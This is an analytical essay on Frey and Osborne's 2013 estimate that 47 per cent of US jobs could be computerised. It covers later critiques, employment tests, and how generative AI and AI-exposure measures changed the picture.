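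Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, noticed the gap between the scores for programmers and developers, because O\*NET lists many related tasks for the two. They tried to work out how much each task contributed to an occupation's score, then checked the results by estimating each occupation's score from related tasks in other occupations. The two scores differed by less than 20 percentage points for more than half of the occupations, but a few were far apart. In the new estimates, compensation and benefits managers fell from 96 per cent to 9.1 per cent, and supervisors of production workers rose from 1.6 per cent to 83 per cent. Brandes and Wattenhofer preferred their own figure for the managers and thought the true figure for the supervisors was somewhere between the two. Their estimates are based on the 2013 scores, so they are not an independent check,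 but they show how much can depend on whether a method compares tasks or nine general ratings.

They also asked what it means for a job to be 87 per cent automatable. The 2013 score is the classifier's estimate of the chance that the whole occupation is automatable, based on how closely it resembles the labelled examples. It is not the share of tasks that machines can do, or the chance that each task is automatable. The programmers' score of 0.48 means that the classifier rated the occupation about as likely to be automatable as not. It is not a forecast that about half of programmers will lose their jobs.

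Most occupations scored near 0 or 1. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which reuses the scores, gives their mean as 0.5 and their standard deviation as 0.38, a very wide spread for numbers between 0 and 1. Frey and Osborne treated the probability scale as a rough timeline and read this pattern as a forecast of two waves of automation with a "technological plateau" between them. Coelli and Borland offer the simpler explanation that a logistic model trained on a nearly even mix of ones and zeros tends to produce scores near both ends. Their explanation is more convincing because the labels contain no dates, so an uncertain case is not necessarily an occupation that will be automated later.

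The dexterity ratings also cast doubt on the plateau. Frey and Osborne expected automation of medium-risk jobs to depend on solving problems of perception and manipulation. If dexterity protects jobs, high-risk occupations should require less of it, but their own average rating for manual dexterity rises from 22 in the low-risk group to 34 in the medium-risk group and 36 in the high-risk group. Originality fits the pattern expected of a bottleneck better, with averages that fall from 51 to 35 to 32.

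Simple averages can mislead because jobs that require dexterity often require little originality or persuasion. When Coelli and Borland ran a logistic regression of the 70 labels on all nine ratings, higher ratings for manual dexterity and cramped work spaces did make a label of 1 less likely. Higher ratings for finger dexterity and negotiation made it more likely, which contradicts the theory. Seventy occupations are too few to separate the effects of nine overlapping ratings with much confidence, but the evidence is clearly weaker for the dexterity bottleneck than for the creative and social ones.

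### Wages, education and skill bias

Frey and Osborne compared each occupation's probability of computerisation with its median wage and the share of its workers who had at least a bachelor's degree. Both had a "strong negative relationship" with that probability, so occupations with higher pay and more educated workers tended to be at lower risk.

For several decades, computers had replaced people mainly in middle-paid routine work, while employment grew in both high-paid cognitive jobs and low-paid manual ones, a pattern economists call polarisation. Between 1980 and 2005, the share of US working hours in service occupations, many of them badly paid, grew by 30 per cent. Frey and Osborne expected the next machines to replace people in this low-paid work, which would end polarisation.

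Coelli and Borland compared the scores with the older distinction between routine and non-routine work. Using 2013 employment, they found that high-risk occupations contained 81 per cent of routine cognitive jobs, 61 per cent of routine manual jobs, 49 per cent of non-routine manual jobs, such as cooking and personal care, and 12 per cent of non-routine cognitive jobs. The scores are therefore largely consistent with the 2003 task grid for office and factory work. They differ from it most for non-routine manual work, where Autor and colleagues had expected computers to have little effect.

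If these estimates were right, the coming technology would be skill-biased, because machines would compete mostly with people who had not been to college. The college wage premium would then rise unless the supply of graduates kept pace with demand. Frey and Osborne did not estimate the effect on wages, which can't be inferred from a ranking of occupations by risk.

The relationship of the scores to wages and education also follows in part from how Frey and Osborne built them. Wages and education were not inputs, as Osborne and Frey stress in defending their method, so the result was not guaranteed. But professional and managerial jobs tend to require originality, negotiation and persuasion, and 24 of the 33 occupations labelled 0 (not automatable) were managerial, professional or technical. A model that treats these abilities as the main obstacles to automation will usually rate graduates'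 jobs as safer. The relationship is only as reliable as the assumptions about what is hard to automate, and *The atomic structure of work* (2026) reports an inversion between the 2013 scores and current AI exposure.

The finding matched a wider consensus at the time. A White House report quoted by the International Business Times described threatened jobs as "highly concentrated among lower-paid, lower-skilled, and less-educated workers".

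### What the authors said they were estimating

Frey and Osborne write in their section on limitations, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." The 47 per cent refers to jobs that machines could potentially do "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They also warn that a score for a whole occupation doesn't reflect cases where machines take over some tasks and leave workers more time for others.

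In 2018, after other researchers had arrived at figures as low as 9 and 14 per cent, Osborne and Frey said, "Our study wasn't even a prediction." They said it had estimated only how exposed existing jobs were to new technology, not the pace of automation.

The formal estimate has no timetable, but Frey and Osborne implied one when they interpreted it. In the 2013 paper, they described two waves of automation and wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

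Most people saw the number without the disclaimers. In 2015, Frey and Osborne worked with the BBC on a web tool called "Will a robot take your job?", which let people look up their own occupation. Oxford University described the tool in its submission to the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research. Even Frey and Osborne's own institution, the Oxford Martin School, called the result "a startling prediction" in *Robot-proof* (2019).

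Osborne and Frey argue that 47 per cent is not extraordinary by historical standards. In 1900, more than 40 per cent of American workers were in agriculture, and by 2018 fewer than 2 per cent were. Someone estimating the potential of new machines in 1900 might well have reached a similar number. The comparison makes the estimate more plausible, but the decline in agricultural employment took most of a century.

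## How the automation estimates have held up

Within five years of the 2013 paper, two teams of economists estimated the share of jobs at high risk of automation, and both estimates were far below the paper's 47 per cent. Both teams started from Frey and Osborne's judgements about what machines could do, so the dispute is mainly about how to turn those judgements into a count of jobs. The estimates can also be tested against employment figures published since then. An estimate can be right about which jobs are most exposed but wrong about how many there are or how soon employers will automate them, so these three questions should be judged separately.

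### Scoring workers instead of occupations

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same automation-risk score. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that people with the same job title often do different tasks, and that machines usually take over tasks rather than whole occupations. They scored workers individually using PIAAC, an OECD survey that asks adults about their skills and what they do at work.

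The PIAAC data identified occupations only by broad group, so Arntz and colleagues couldn't match each American worker to a single 2013 score. One group, personal service workers, includes both waiters, who scored 0.94, and hairdressers, who scored 0.11. They dealt with this problem in four steps:

1. They gave each worker every score in the worker's group, with equal weight.
2. They estimated an equation that predicts the scores from workers' tasks and from other characteristics, such as education and income.
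3. They gave more weight to the scores closest to the equation's prediction for that worker, then estimated the equation again.
4. They repeated this until the weights settled, and used the final predictions as the workers' own scores.

By this method, 9 per cent of American workers scored at least 0.7, Frey and Osborne's threshold for high risk. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9 per cent, and national figures ranged from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria. Other economists had applied the 2013 scores directly to German occupations and put 59 per cent of jobs there at risk.

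In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), the same three economists calculated that allowing for different tasks within occupations, and changing nothing else, reduced the share of US jobs at high risk from 38 to 9 per cent. The nine-point difference between their initial 38 per cent and Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent must have a different source.

In *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) made another estimate for the OECD, using more detailed occupations and job characteristics closer to the original bottlenecks. They used the Canadian part of PIAAC because it classified occupations more finely, according to slides Quintini (2019) presented under the same title. They estimated that about 14 per cent of jobs across the OECD countries in the survey were at high risk of automation. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) gives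 a range across countries from 6.5 per cent in Norway to 34.6 per cent in Slovakia. Hyee notes in another OECD report that the figure for the United States was 10 per cent.

### Ten clerks with one job title

An invented example shows how scoring workers separately can change the count. Ten clerks share a job title, but they divide their time differently.

| Number of clerks | Main work | Score of each clerk |
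|---|---|---|
| 3 | Entering invoices alone | 0.95 |
| 4 | Entering invoices and sorting out errors with colleagues | 0.68 |
| 3 | Settling disputes with customers and suppliers | 0.61 |

The ten clerks have an average score of 0.74. Applying that score to the whole occupation puts all ten jobs at high risk, but scoring each clerk individually puts only three at high risk.

Variation can also raise the count. If the seven lower-scoring clerks each scored 0.55, the average would be 0.67 and an occupation-level count would include no high-risk jobs, but a count of individual workers would still include three.

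Variation between workers also makes little difference when an occupation's average score is close to 1. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a score of 0.98. If ten clerks averaged 0.98, none of them could score below 0.7, because the average would then be below 0.97 even if the other nine scored 1. A method that moves most bookkeepers out of the high-risk group must therefore lower their average score as well as allow for differences between them.

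Arntz and colleagues give a reason to lower Frey and Osborne's estimates. In a survey with more detailed occupation codes, only 24 per cent of bookkeeping clerks did their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. The figure was 4 per cent among retail salespeople, whose jobs Frey and Osborne gave a 0.92 probability of automation. Such high scores are hard to square with their rule that machines must be able to do every task in a job. But the survey doesn't establish that the contact is hard to automate, or even necessary. For example, a clerk who asks a colleague for a missing figure wouldn't need to if the software already had it.

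The statistical method also lowers high scores. Predictions from this kind of equation normally vary less than the scores being predicted, because the survey answers don't explain all the differences between occupations. Many of the 2013 scores were close to 0 or 1, but Arntz and colleagues' predictions were nearer the middle, so fewer reached 0.7. Some of that drop would have happened even if everyone in an occupation did identical work.

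Coelli and Borland think the data explain most of the fall to 9 per cent. PIAAC sorts workers into only 39 occupational groups and covers a fixed set of tasks, so it misses many of the differences between occupations in the same group. If they are right, the lower estimate is weak evidence that people with the same job title face very different risks.

### Frey and Osborne's reply

Osborne and Frey replied in 2018 that tasks vary too little within occupations to explain such a large gap. They argued that a taxi driver or cashier does essentially the same job everywhere. Where tasks do vary, employers can simplify them to suit machines. Farm labourers in 1900 worked in different soils and weather, but nearly all of them in the developed world eventually adopted the tractor.

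This argument is convincing for drivers but less convincing for bookkeepers, whose work depends more on the firm's size and on who else works there. The tractor is also better evidence of what machines can eventually replace than of what they will replace within two decades.

Osborne and Frey also objected to Arntz and colleagues' use of personal characteristics in their equation. It implies that a woman with a PhD who drives a taxi is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven one for decades. Education and income might reveal something about tasks that the survey missed, but a self-driving car would replace both drivers. Including personal characteristics can't be the main reason for the gap between the estimates, because Nedelkoska and Quintini left out demographic characteristics and still put only 10 per cent of US jobs at high risk.

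Finally, Osborne and Frey argued that their model had a higher AUC than the OECD's. But the AUC measures only how well a model ranks the hand-labelled occupations, not how many jobs should score above 0.7. The labels also apply to whole occupations, so they contain no information about how workers in the same occupation differ. Osborne and Frey point out that the 70 labels are the only data on automatability behind any of these estimates. If the labels overstate automatability, the error affects the lower estimates too.

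The 0.7 cut-off makes the results look further apart than they are. In Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimates, 14 per cent of jobs scored above 0.7 and another 32 per cent scored between 0.5 and 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have put 46 per cent at high risk. Their median job scored 0.48. By Coelli and Borland's count, the median US job in Frey and Osborne's estimates scored between 0.65 and 0.70. The two medians cover different countries, but they are much closer than the high-risk shares of 14 and 47 per cent.

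The true share of jobs that machines could do in full in 2013 is still unknown. Coelli and Borland argue that the 2013 scores are too high, and suspect that machine learning experts overrate their own technology, much as surgeons have been found to overrate their treatments. The comparison with surgeons is only an analogy, and questionable labels, such as the one classing accountants as fully automatable, are better evidence that 47 per cent was too high. The 9 per cent estimate is no more reliable, because it depends on a cut-off designed for a different spread of scores.

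### Testing the ranking against job growth

Frey and Osborne's ranking contained some information about later job growth, but little beyond what economists could have got from the 2003 task grid. Coelli and Borland compared the scores with changes in employment in 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018. Because the scores weren't employment forecasts, they tested only whether occupations with higher scores grew more slowly.

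On average, high-risk occupations grew more slowly than the rest, by about 7 per cent compared with about 11 per cent, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. Using the full range of risk scores gave a clearer result. An occupation scoring 1 was expected to grow 6.6 percentage points less than one scoring 0. Even so, the scores explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in growth.

Coelli and Borland then took account of whether each occupation was routine or non-routine, and manual or cognitive. The difference associated with the scores shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Routine cognitive occupations, mainly in offices and sales, had grown by about 1 per cent, and the other three groups by 11 to 12 per cent. Frey and Osborne had presented their method as an advance on these older categories, but this test doesn't support that claim. The scores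 may still contain extra information that five years of data can't reveal, because they overlap so much with the categories.

The scores differed most from the grid on non-routine manual work. One occupation of this kind that Frey and Osborne put at high risk was personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people with daily life. Their number rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018. By May 2025, home health and personal care aides together formed the largest occupation in the country, with 4.3 million jobs, according to the BLS's *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025*. (The BLS is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.)

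Frey and Osborne's theory that perception and manipulation protect jobs may have held up better than their scores. Coelli and Borland found that the occupations needing the least of these abilities grew about 6 points less than those in the middle, which fits the theory. The 2013 scores, however, tended to be riskier for dexterous work. The evidence for the theory is still mixed, because the occupations needing the most perception and manipulation didn't outgrow the middle group.

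Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez tested the OECD's own risk estimates in 21 countries. They found that employment grew by 6 per cent between 2012 and 2019 in the riskier half of 38 occupational groups and by 18 per cent in the safer half. These averages give small and large groups equal weight, and there were some large exceptions. Food preparation assistants, for example, had the highest estimated risk but the second-fastest growth. Countries with more jobs at risk didn't have slower employment growth overall, perhaps because automation also raised productivity and demand.

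Georgieff and Milanez's results also bear on the race between education and technology. In 2012, 74 per cent of workers with little education were in the half of occupations at higher risk of automation, compared with 13 per cent of highly educated workers. Employment in those occupations grew slowly, yet the employment rate of less educated people kept pace with that of other groups, mainly because there were fewer of them. Their share of the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points on average, so supply shrank along with demand. This is the mechanism of the race model, although the study measured employment rather than pay.

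Total employment can also conceal job losses, because an occupation may grow while employers replace some of its workers with people who are better at using the new technology. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore compared several automation measures with state records of people receiving unemployment benefits between 2010 and 2020. Frey and Osborne's scores explained 0.1 per cent of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, states and months. Arntz and colleagues' scores explained 10.7 per cent, the most of any single measure, and all the measures together explained 29.1 per cent.

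This favours scoring workers by their tasks, but it doesn't establish that 9 per cent is the right level. Arntz and colleagues' equation includes income and education, which may affect unemployment for reasons unrelated to machines, so their measure could predict who loses work without being right about why. Education is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the share of graduates in an occupation explained only 1.8 per cent by itself.

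### High-scoring occupations since 2013

Handel (2022), in the BLS's *Monthly Labor Review*, followed 27 occupations that prominent writers on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk. Their combined employment grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than total US employment. Earlier computers had probably had little effect on some of these occupations, such as truck driving and cleaning, so any job losses there would have pointed to robots and AI. Employment in that group grew by 13.9 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent in the others, which included cashiers and telemarketers.

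The table shows five occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as high risk. The 2025 figures come from the BLS's count of the largest occupations, and the earlier ones come from Handel.

| Occupation | 2013 score | Earlier employment | Later employment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 342,000 (2008) | 168,000 (2018) | −51% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | 3.4 million (2009) | 3.1 million (2025) | −10% |
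| Retail salespersons | 0.92 | 4.2 million (2009) | 3.9 million (2025) | −7% |
| Fast food and counter workers | Over 0.9 | 3.2 million (2009) | 3.9 million (2025) | +22% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | 1.8 million (2008) | 2.0 million (2018) | +9% |

Each row uses a single data series, but only the rows for telemarketers and truck drivers include self-employed people. The percentage changes also cover periods of different lengths.

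Telemarketers had one of the highest scores and lost half their jobs, which is consistent with the ranking, but BLS economists attribute most of the fall to "do not call" registries and caller ID, which made it harder to reach people by phone. The number of computer programmers fell by 41 per cent over the same decade. BLS economists project a further decline, which they attribute mostly to offshoring.

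Technology is a more likely cause of the fall in the number of cashiers. The BLS expects the number to keep falling because of self-service checkouts and online shopping. Neither requires a machine that can do everything a cashier does. Customers scan the goods themselves at a self-service checkout, and an online shop has no till. As with the lamplighters, employers have changed how they provide the service so that they need fewer people.

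Handel compares the employment record with a 47 per cent fall in total employment over 20 years, which he treats as Frey and Osborne's forecast. Nothing close to that has happened, but their 2013 paper estimated technical potential and did not forecast such a fall. His figures are therefore good evidence against the popular reading of the paper, but weaker evidence against its estimate.

### The two decades to 2033

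Frey and Osborne's timeframe of "perhaps a decade or two" ends between 2023 and 2033. Properly testing their formal claim would require checking whether machines can do every task in the high-scoring occupations, even if no one uses them for it. Employment figures are more useful for testing their looser suggestion that these occupations would be automated "relatively soon".

So far, that suggestion has been wrong for most of the large occupations in the table. Frey and Osborne read the scores as a rough timeline, which would put cashiers among the first jobs to be automated. About nine in ten cashier jobs from 2009 remained in 2025. The BLS projects a further 6 per cent fall by 2035, which would leave millions of cashiers two years after the end of Frey and Osborne's range. It also expects about 521,300 openings a year, all to replace people who change occupation or leave the workforce.

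These projections could be too cautious. The BLS projected that telemarketer jobs would fall by 11 per cent and programmer jobs by 3 per cent between 2008 and 2018, but they fell by 51 and 41 per cent. Its projection for Handel's 27 occupations as a group was much more accurate, at 7.8 per cent growth against an actual 7.5 per cent. Most tests of the scores use data from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they provide little evidence of how employers will respond to newer systems.

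Earlier technologies took a long time to have their full effect on employment. Between 1999 and 2018, the number of data entry keyers in the United States fell by 66 per cent and the number of word processors and typists by 80 per cent. Handel links these losses to the spread of microcomputers, which began in the early 1980s. Occupations that lost more than 45 per cent of their jobs over those 19 years had employed only about 6 per cent of workers in 1999. If the technologies that Frey and Osborne assessed in 2013 spread at a similar pace, many of the resulting job losses will come after 2033.

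## What generative AI changed in the framework

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. In 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, Frey and Osborne reappraised their 2013 paper in an article that the *Brown Journal of World Affairs* published in 2024. They asked whether they had underestimated what machines would soon be able to do.

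Frey and Osborne concluded that machines could now do considerably more, but that the three bottlenecks would still limit automation without a major breakthrough. They gave no new figure to replace the 47 per cent. Meyer (2023), in *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*, explains that they expected AI to make jobs easier more often than it eliminated them.

### The claims of the reappraisal

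In 2013, a job that required social intelligence counted as protected whether people did it face to face or by email. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne thought machines could potentially do any task that people could do remotely. The risk of automation also depended on the relationship. Amazon, for example, gave large brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and used AI for smaller contracts. Frey and Osborne expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear.

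They also expected in-person contact to become more valuable. If AI writes everyone's love letters, a good letter no longer sets anyone apart, and more depends on the first date. They cited research showing that some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and that venture capital investors relied more on people they already knew when the pandemic stopped in-person meetings. These findings suggest that trust matters at work, but neither compares a person with an AI system.

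Frey and Osborne also argued that people would stay involved wherever mistakes had serious consequences. Language models sometimes invent facts, and an editor can delete a made-up reference, but nobody can reverse a fatal crash. Frey and Osborne therefore expected companies to use AI in customer service long before they trusted it in traffic. Even in low-stakes work, someone still had to write the request, choose among the results and edit them.

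Frey told Meyer that, in creative work, generative AI suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs". According to the reappraisal, AI might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*. Frey and Osborne also doubt that analysing impressionist paintings could have led anyone to present a porcelain urinal as art, as Marcel Duchamp did. In a crowdsourcing experiment they cite, AI's solutions to a business problem were potentially valuable but generally less novel than people's.

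Finally, Frey and Osborne argued that AI would open skilled work to less skilled people. Models trained on much of the internet produce roughly average work, which helps below-average workers most. In one experiment, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56 per cent faster, and the least experienced gained the most. Frey and Osborne compared this to satellite navigation, which let people drive taxis without knowing the streets. When Uber entered a city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 per cent. Frey and Osborne expected writers and designers to face similar competition.

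Frey and Osborne's least accurate forecast was about the technology itself. They thought language models might already be close to their upper limit, because developers had used so much of the available text and training was so expensive. In *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (2023), they added that computer chips might stop improving at the usual rate around 2025. They allowed that a major breakthrough could change this, and it is debatable which later advances count as one. But their reasons for expecting a plateau were wrong, or at least very premature.

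### Creativity and the mathematicians

In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians only a 0.047 probability of computerisation. They used the occupation as an example of scientific work protected by creative intelligence, because it includes developing new mathematical principles.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 per cent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

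Some of this work is hard to describe as a sequel. One of the October proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Frey had given a more general reason to doubt that AI could make such discoveries in a 2025 interview on the SuperDataScience podcast, *AI, Automation and the Future of Work*. He described a thought experiment by two Oxford colleagues about a language model trained on everything available in 1900. Its data would have included many failed attempts at human flight, so it would probably not have invented the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Frey concluded that people's role in frontier discovery was safe for now, though he accepted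 that this could change.

By that reasoning, a model should struggle to reach a conclusion that most experts don't expect. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows as the grids get larger. Andreas Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that many researchers had expected it to be 2.

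These results contradict the claim about breakthroughs, but they fit Frey and Osborne's older rule that engineers can automate a task once they can specify the problem and check for success. Proofs can be checked for validity, and OpenAI supplied the problems, about 4,000 in all, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Nobody has a comparable check for whether a question is worth asking or whether a urinal is art. In 2023, Frey and Osborne wrote that much human creativity lies in deciding what the goal should be. That part of the bottleneck may well remain, but it keeps far less work from being automated than "originality" did in the 2013 model.

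Mathematicians' career expectations have changed too. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before the October release. The survey measures what respondents expect and doesn't count lost jobs. Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's work, so a machine that can do it doesn't meet the 2013 standard of performing every task in the occupation.

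### Social intelligence in text and in person

In 2013, Frey and Osborne cited the failure of programs to pass as human in text conversations as evidence for the social bottleneck. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was human. When GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time.

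Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They followed Alan Turing's original instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the model, the older GPT-4, for a person. They also objected to the time limits in other experiments.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish with no time limit, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected it to fail, partly because models are trained on relatively little Finnish and partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from the formal language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges often took slang as a sign of a human writer, and those who relied on language were wrong more often than right. However, 36 games may be too few to detect a modest ability to distinguish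 the human from the model. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven also worked on, a model produced the right slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

Persuasion is closer to what employers pay for than passing as human is, and it was one of the nine ratings in the 2013 model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a UK policy by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. They measured how much each conversation changed people's agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

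| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

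AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So AI didn't need better social skills than a champion debater to win. As with the lamplighters, a different method made the human ability unnecessary. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

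These experiments strongly support the claim that machines can do social work remotely. They don't settle whether in-person contact will gain value, because the persuaders and their audiences were strangers who communicated only by text. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots with a video of a human advocate talking about immigration, and every chatbot was more persuasive. But the video lasted a minute at most and, unlike the chatbots, couldn't answer objections, so the comparison is weak evidence of how persuasive a person can be in the same room.

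### Driverless cars and robots

In their original 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over much of driving. They were less optimistic in their 2023 reappraisal. They acknowledged robotaxi trials in several cities, but expected automation to remain mostly in structured places such as warehouses, because roads produce too many rare events that are missing from the training data.

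The earlier view has held up better. By September 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was carrying passengers without drivers in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

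City streets are therefore no longer a good example of a place too unpredictable for machines. But self-driving cars still work within defined areas, and they now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Those empty miles make each ride more expensive to provide, so a company can solve the technical problem and still struggle to undercut human drivers.

In his 2025 interview with SuperDataScience, Frey was less worried about public caution than he had been two years earlier. He compared driverless cars to automatic lifts, which unions had said people would be afraid to use without an operator. He expected attitudes to change quickly as people tried the cars, but thought the transformation of transport was still at an early stage.

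Driving mainly tests perception, since a robotaxi doesn't have to pick anything up. General-purpose robots that could clean a cluttered house or repair a pipe would test manipulation, the other half of the bottleneck. Frey said in 2025 that robotics had progressed noticeably, but more slowly than AI, and he still recommended learning practical manual skills. He thought plumbers, electricians and gardeners might gain higher status than lawyers. His view is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but manipulation does appear to be the bottleneck that generative AI has changed least.

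### How economists measure AI exposure

Generative AI also changed how economists estimate which jobs technology will affect. Most now use some version of AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The best-known measure comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They began with 19,265 tasks from O\*NET and asked whether a language model could cut the time each one takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Each task got one of three labels:

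- E0: the model would not save that much time, or would make the work worse.
- E1: the model could do it through an ordinary chatbot.
- E2: the model could do it only with additional software built around it.

They calculated three scores for each occupation from these labels. Alpha (α) counts only the E1 tasks, beta (β) adds half of the E2 tasks, and zeta (ζ) adds all of them. An imaginary job with ten equally important tasks, two labelled E1 and four labelled E2, would have an α of 0.2, a β of 0.4 and a ζ of 0.6.

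Eloundou and colleagues used β to estimate that about 80 per cent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on which score is used. Based on the human raters' judgements, it is 3 per cent with α and 49 per cent with ζ, a range about as wide as that of the estimates from the 2013 method.

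People and GPT-4 both did the labelling, and their β labels matched only about 66 per cent of the time. The human raters knew language models well but mostly hadn't worked in the occupations they rated. Barbers came out as fairly exposed, which Eloundou and colleagues call a curious result.

An exposure score and a 2013 probability can look alike, but they measure different things:

| | Probability of computerisation (2013) | AI exposure (β) |
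|---|---|---|
| What the raters judged | Whole occupations | Individual tasks or work activities |
| Question | Could machines do every task? | Could AI halve the time? |
| Technology | Any computer-controlled equipment, including robots | Language models and software built on them |
| Meaning of 0.5 | The occupation is as likely to be automatable as not | For example, AI could speed up half the tasks directly |

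The 2013 classifier gave mathematicians less than a 5 per cent chance of being automatable, while the human raters in 2023 gave them a ζ of 100 per cent. The two results are compatible because AI could speed up all of a mathematician's tasks and still leave the mathematician in charge of them.

### The reversed education gradient

In 2013, the safest workers on Frey and Osborne's list tended to be the best paid and most educated. Exposure to generative AI mostly runs the other way. Eloundou and colleagues grouped occupations by how much preparation they require, and the human ratings gave these results:

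| Preparation | Typical education | Average exposure (β) | Workers in occupations with more than half of tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | High school, sometimes not required | 0.06 | 0% |
| 3 to 12 months | High school | 0.16 | 6.1% |
| 1 to 2 years | Vocational or associate's degree | 0.26 | 10.6% |
| 2 to 4 years | Bachelor's degree | 0.47 | 34.5% |
| Over 4 years | Master's degree or higher | 0.43 | 26.5% |

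Exposure is highest in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree, and slightly lower in those that need more. Records of actual use show a similar pattern. In 2026, Anthropic combined the β scores with data on which work tasks people used its chatbot, Claude, for. Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 per cent more than those in occupations with no measurable use, and were more likely to have graduate degrees (17.4 per cent compared with 4.5 per cent). Claude's users may not be typical of everyone who uses AI at work, but the estimates that don't rely on them give similar results.

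The new ranking does not simply reverse the old one. After accounting for wages and several other measures of technology, Eloundou and colleagues found that an occupation with a 2013 score of 1 had only about 0.04 less exposure than one with a score of 0. Some office jobs rank high on both. Accountants and auditors scored 0.94 in 2013, and GPT-4 rated all their tasks as exposed under ζ.

The reversal also comes partly from measuring a different technology. The 2013 scores covered robots, which threatened manual work, whereas language models can't do physical tasks. Manual workers' low exposure to generative AI doesn't make them safe from other machines.

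### What exposure means for skill bias and pay

Generative AI can do some of the non-routine cognitive work that gave graduates their advantage over earlier computers. If employers use it in place of graduates, technological change may stop being skill-biased, and the college wage premium could narrow even if the supply of graduates doesn't grow.

Exposure scores can't establish that this will happen, because they don't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. Suppose AI cuts the time a consultant needs to write a report from ten hours to five, and the price of a report falls. For the same exposure score, the work for consultants would fall by a quarter if clients bought one and a half times as many reports, but rise by half if they bought three times as many.

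How people use AI may matter more than how many tasks it could affect. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) found a small positive correlation between exposure and income. Uses that helped workers were associated with higher wages, and uses that automated their tasks were associated with lower ones. These correlations across occupations don't show that AI caused the differences in pay.

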